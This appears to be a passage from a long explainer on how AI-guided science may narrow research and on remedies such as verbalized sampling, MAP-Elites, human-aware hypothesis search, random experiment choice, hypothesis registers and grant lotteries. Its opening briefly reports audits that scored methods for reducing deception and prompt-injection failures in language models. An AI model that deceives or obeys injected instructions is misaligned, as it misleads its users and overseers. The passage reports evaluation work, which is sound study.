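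Chen and colleagues' results show signs of this limit. They ranked methods for reducing deception by benchmark score and audited four of them with Petri, which gives safer models lower scores. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one in the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the winner did no measurably better on the audit than the middle method. For prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden from the user, the winner scored 2.1, only slightly better than the 2.5 of a mid-ranked method. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a rule, and the small models may already have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

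Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them. Bowkis and colleagues think a large volume of papers could make evaluation harder, because hurried reviewers miss more and a larger set can hide more shared assumptions. An agent could select the few most important papers for people to read, but they would then have to trust its judgement.

The strength of the volume argument also depends on the kind of work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments, making particular AI systems safer, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Both Anthropic experiments automated the first two, with targets that people had set. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues that handing over such "number-go-up tasks" would free human researchers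 to design new measures and interpret surprising results. People would then be responsible for noticing what the benchmarks leave out, but at $4 an hour the agents can produce results much faster than people can examine them.

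## What keeps AI-guided research broad, and at what cost?

A remedy that broadens one search may not make laboratories differ from one another. Several remedies have had mixed results. Agents that started from different human ideas soon converged, combining models from several companies added little variety, and tailored advice helped simulated teams less when they relied on it heavily. Other remedies range from rewording a prompt to changing how funders award grants.

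### Asking for several answers instead of one

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for five answers and the probability of each, instead of a single answer. Users can also request only answers with a probability below 10%, which pushes the model towards less common ones.

The method follows from their explanation of why preference tuning makes models repeat themselves. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, people tended to prefer the more typical text. If several answers are equally good, tuning on such preferences makes the probability of each answer y proportional to

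π(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here π(y) is the answer's probability before tuning, α is how strongly raters favour typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. In the earlier example, where one familiar idea has a probability of 40% and four unusual ones have 15% each, a γ of 2 would raise the familiar idea to 64% and lower each unusual one to 9%.

A tuned model asked for one answer will usually give the familiar one. Zhang and colleagues argue that when the model is asked for a range of answers with probabilities, it will most likely produce a list resembling what it learned before tuning. In creative writing, asking this way made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time.

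| | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list produced nearly all of the gain, but for stories most of the gain came from the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the method to generate hypotheses but didn't test that use.

The simplest version lowered the quality of the writing, though less so in larger models. Forcing answers to differ can do more harm. In *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026), a language model wrote four hypotheses about each fact, and a search program used them to search for the matching concept in a large classification. With ordinary random sampling, the search results included the right concept for 73.5% of facts. Using a prompt that required variety made the results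 overlap less, but the share fell to 66.4% because each hypothesis was less accurate.

Mixing models can also reduce variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions with many valid answers and scored the total quality of the distinct answers. On one set of questions, the best single model scored 23.8% of the maximum, compared with 18.1% for picking a model at random for each question. The random picks gave better answers on average but far fewer distinct ones. A program trained to pick a suitable model for each question scored 26.3%.

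These methods show each laboratory a broader range of hypotheses. Whether different laboratories then pursue different hypotheses depends on how each one chooses from its list. If two laboratories each draw one hypothesis at random from the tuned model in the example, they have a 44% chance of drawing the same one. Restoring the original probabilities would lower that to 25%. But if both always take the most likely hypothesis, they will still make the same choice.

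Other researchers change the system instead of the prompt. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to train models so that users can control how varied the answers are. In *Mechanist* (2026), an AI research system drew on a graph of scientific knowledge. Without the graph, its hypotheses were less diverse and their diversity levelled off sooner. If many laboratories used the same graph, however, they could all end up exploring the same wider range of hypotheses.

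### Keeping the best of each kind

Many search programs keep only the best solution they have found. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind. A laboratory looking for catalysts could use it as follows:

1. The laboratory chooses a measure of performance, such as yield, and the features in which it wants variety, such as price and operating temperature. Dividing each feature into ten bands gives 100 cells.
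2. The program generates some random catalysts, measures them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher yield.
3. The program picks an occupied cell at random and makes a modified copy of the catalyst in it.
4. It measures the copy's yield and features to find out which cell the copy belongs in.
5. If that cell is empty or holds a worse catalyst, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards it. The program then returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

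MAP-Elites can keep a cheap catalyst with a 60% yield even if an expensive one yields 90%, because it compares catalysts only within the same cell. A later change to the cheap catalyst might produce one better than either. According to Mouret and Clune, this is why MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than searches that select only for the highest score. They tested it on neural networks and on simulated and real soft robots, but called their experiments preliminary.

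AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, stores earlier programs in an archive partly inspired by MAP-Elites. He and colleagues tested a related idea on code-editing loops, using diversity-aware sampling to favour kinds of edit that had recently been rare. Its success suggests that protecting different kinds of solution can help a research agent, but they didn't test MAP-Elites itself.

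The number of experiments needed rises quickly with the number of features, because the number of cells grows exponentially, as Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*. Six features with ten bands each would need a million cells. The dye-mixing laboratory's 48 experiments couldn't have filled even half of the 100 cells needed for two features. Vassiliades and colleagues' version of the algorithm divides the space into a fixed number of regions instead, but a laboratory that can run only a few experiments would still have to use very broad categories.

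MAP-Elites also guarantees variety only in the features that people chose. It broadens a single run, but ten laboratories using the same features could build similar maps. They would explore a wider range if they divided the map's cells among themselves.

### Looking where scientists aren't

Software can also steer research away from what human researchers are likely to study. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a program to predict scientists' next discoveries, then adapted it to find promising ones that scientists would probably miss. They counted a discovery as the first published link between a material and a property, such as a drug and a disease it might treat.

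The program represents the literature as a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. It then takes random walks through the network. A walk might go from a property to a paper about it, then to one of that paper's authors, then to another paper by the same author, and finally to a material in that paper. If many walks lead from a property to a material, many researchers are well placed to think of connecting the two.

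This program's predictions about energy materials were about twice as precise as those of a program that used only the text of papers. Of the 50 COVID-19 treatments it picked, 38% entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-based program. That shows that this program could predict what scientists would test, but not that the treatments worked.

To find neglected hypotheses, the program combines two scores. Plausibility measures how closely the literature's wording associates a material with a property, and distance measures how far apart they are in the network of authors. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, determines how the program weighs them. In a simplified form,

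score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance

The table applies this to three invented materials.

| Material | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.25 | Score at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

At 0, the program chooses A, which researchers will probably test anyway. At 0.25, it chooses B, which is nearly as plausible but much less likely to occur to them. At 0.8, it chooses C, which is far from everyone's work but probably useless.

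Sourati and Evans tested the program on energy materials and 400 diseases, mostly using literature published before 2001. As β rose, fewer of the proposed links appeared in later papers, and those that did generally took longer. But the proposals' estimated quality didn't collapse until β was nearly 0.4. At moderate settings, the proposals had higher estimated quality on average than the discoveries scientists published. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3.

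The quality estimates came from physical theory and data on protein interactions, not from new experiments, and covered only about 45% of the properties. A material can score well on such an estimate and still be toxic or impossible to make. Laboratories may have tried some of the "neglected" combinations and never published the failures. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals with no human counterpart, so experiments would be needed to find out how many of these hypotheses are worth pursuing.

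This remedy works across a field because it uses information about what everyone has studied. But if every laboratory used the same network and the same β, they would all get the same list of neglected hypotheses and would need to divide it or choose from it at random. Sourati and Evans also warn that someone could use the program as a "scoop-machine" to find the discoveries that rivals are about to make.

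### Leaving some experiments to chance

Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman used a simulation to test whether scientists would learn more by choosing experiments at random. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes how simulated scientists investigated an artificial world, developed theories about it and shared what they found. Some chose experiments at random, while others chose them to confirm a theory, falsify one or settle a disagreement between two.

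Jessica Hullman's *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) discusses an early version of the study. Each theory was a small neural network that had to represent the observations in a simpler form. The researchers tested each one on the data the scientists had collected and on a representative sample of the whole artificial world.

Choosing experiments at random led to the best theories. Scientists who let theories guide their experiments collected a narrower set of data, which was easier to explain, so they thought they were doing well. Sharing their results didn't reveal the mistake. Dubova wrote, in reply to comments on Hullman's post, that the team had expected falsification to do better than random choice but couldn't find any setting in which theory-guided choice did better.

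Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) compared ways of choosing experiments in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*. They generated data from four established models of human thinking, and software had to recover each model's behaviour by choosing 500 experiments. Random choice did best in most comparisons, and the theory-guided strategies often did badly because they sampled too narrowly. But for a model of how people choose between gambles, a strategy of looking for errors in the current theory beat random choice.

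A dispute in economics shows how choosing experiments to suit a theory can mislead real researchers. Game theorists disagreed about whether people's choices match the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. According to a reader of Hullman's post, believers tested games where the prediction worked, while sceptics tested games where it failed. Testing randomly selected games could show how often the prediction worked in general.

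Random choice still requires someone to define the possibilities, and Hullman points out that this decision involves a theory about what matters. Neither random choice nor an acquisition function can pick an experiment that nobody put on the list. Another reader objected that scientists want useful accuracy, whereas a theory can gain accuracy by describing large, uninteresting parts of the world.

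The biggest practical problem with choosing experiments at random is the number of possible experiments. An essay in The Transmitter warns that working without hypotheses leads to "random walk science". Suppose a laboratory chooses ten of its 100 experiments at random. If 5% of the possible experiments would reveal something important, it has a 40% chance of running at least one of them. If only 0.1% would, its chance is 1%. Together, ten such laboratories would have chances of about 99% and 10%.

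Choosing a share of experiments at random therefore sacrifices little when good results are common, as they were for Jia and colleagues' crystals, but may achieve almost nothing when good results are rare. It broadens each laboratory's search and, if each laboratory makes its own random choices, makes the laboratories differ from one another. In Musslick and colleagues' simulations, each strategy chose all 500 experiments, so the results don't show what a small random share would achieve. Dubova herself says it is too early for scientists to replace carefully designed experiments with random ones.

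### Registers and failed experiments

Laboratories can more easily avoid repeating one another's work if they know what the others plan to test. Harshit Bisht and colleagues, in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose that AI scientists should have to record every hypothesis in a public database before testing it, which the software could do automatically. Medical researchers already have to register clinical trials, which makes it harder to hide unfavourable results. A register of AI hypotheses could also show which ideas many systems were proposing, and developers could use that information to train systems to propose different ones.

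The register would mainly reduce duplication between laboratories. A planner could treat each registered experiment as already under way, as Desautels and colleagues' batch rule does. But competitors may not want to reveal their plans, and Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting everyone to comply would be difficult. A laboratory could also register thousands of hypotheses it had no intention of testing.

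The register would need a rule for deciding when two hypotheses are the same. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) found that the measured diversity of AI hypotheses depends on which rule is used. A planner might avoid an idea that nobody was testing if the rule is too loose, or miss a duplicate in different words if it is too strict.

Bisht and colleagues also want journals to accept negative results and funders to require records of failed experiments. They describe a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model trained on previously unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenites. Such records could keep AI systems across a field from recommending experiments that have already failed.

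Keeping the records takes time, and a failure can be hard to interpret. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment would detect the effect only 30% of the time if it were real. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the hypothesis is true falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

If every laboratory treated the published failure as a refutation, they would all abandon an idea that still had a good chance of being right, much as Zollman's medical researchers did. A useful record would therefore need to include the experiment's conditions and its chance of detecting a real effect.

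### Changing what gets funded

AI tools tend to suit problems that have plenty of data and an easily measured goal. In Bisht and colleagues' example of battery materials, researchers can ask a system to improve how well a material conducts ions while neglecting whether anyone could manufacture or recycle it. Funders could widen the range of problems that AI can help with in a field by paying for data on neglected questions.

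The datasets might not have to be large. Jia and colleagues' better chemistry model was trained on only 370 reactions. But in some subjects, data is scarce because each measurement is slow or expensive, so the same money would buy fewer results. None of the evidence so far comes from a trial of such a fund, so the case for these funds rests on this reasoning.

Funders can also narrow a field through the proposals they choose. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that AI reviewers could reward grant proposals for resembling past work. A partial lottery would limit that effect. Reviewers reject unsound proposals, and the funder then awards some or all of the grants by random draw from the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation and the Volkswagen Foundation have both used draws for some grants.

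Suppose 100 sound proposals, 40 of them unusual, compete for 20 grants. If reviewers slightly prefer familiar ideas, the 20 proposals they rank highest might all be familiar. Choosing 20 at random would fund eight unusual proposals on average.

The drawback of a lottery is that it doesn't use what reviewers know. Suppose 20 of the 100 proposals would succeed, including six of the 20 that reviewers rank highest and three of the top ten. Funding the top 20 gives six successes, while awarding all 20 grants by lottery gives four on average. Awarding ten by rank and ten by lottery gives about five.

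A funding lottery can only pick from the ideas people submit, so if most applicants asked the same AI what to propose, the funder would be drawing from a narrow set.

### When a narrower search is better

If researchers already know where the good answers are, searching elsewhere wastes laboratory time. Converging quickly on a right answer also lets people use it sooner. In one of Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, scientists with sparse connections always found the better treatment, but they took almost 2,000 rounds instead of 20. If each round were a month of medical research, patients would wait more than 160 extra years, and reliability would improve by less than one percentage point.

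Whether exploration is worthwhile also depends on who benefits. Suppose each experiment in a known good region is worth one unit to a laboratory, so a laboratory that uses ten experiments to explore instead gives up ten units. If a new region would be worth 200 units, exploring is worthwhile for the laboratory only when its chance of finding that region is above 5%. If nine other laboratories would each gain 200 units from the same discovery, exploring is worthwhile for the ten laboratories together when the chance is above 0.5%.

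Between those two figures, a laboratory that considers only its own gains will explore too little, so a funder has a reason to pay for a broader search. Below 0.5%, even the group would do better to stay in the known region.

A project gives up less by exploring once experiments in the familiar region stop producing much. But slow progress doesn't always mean that a search is stuck, as Almasi and colleagues' test on a narrow valley showed.
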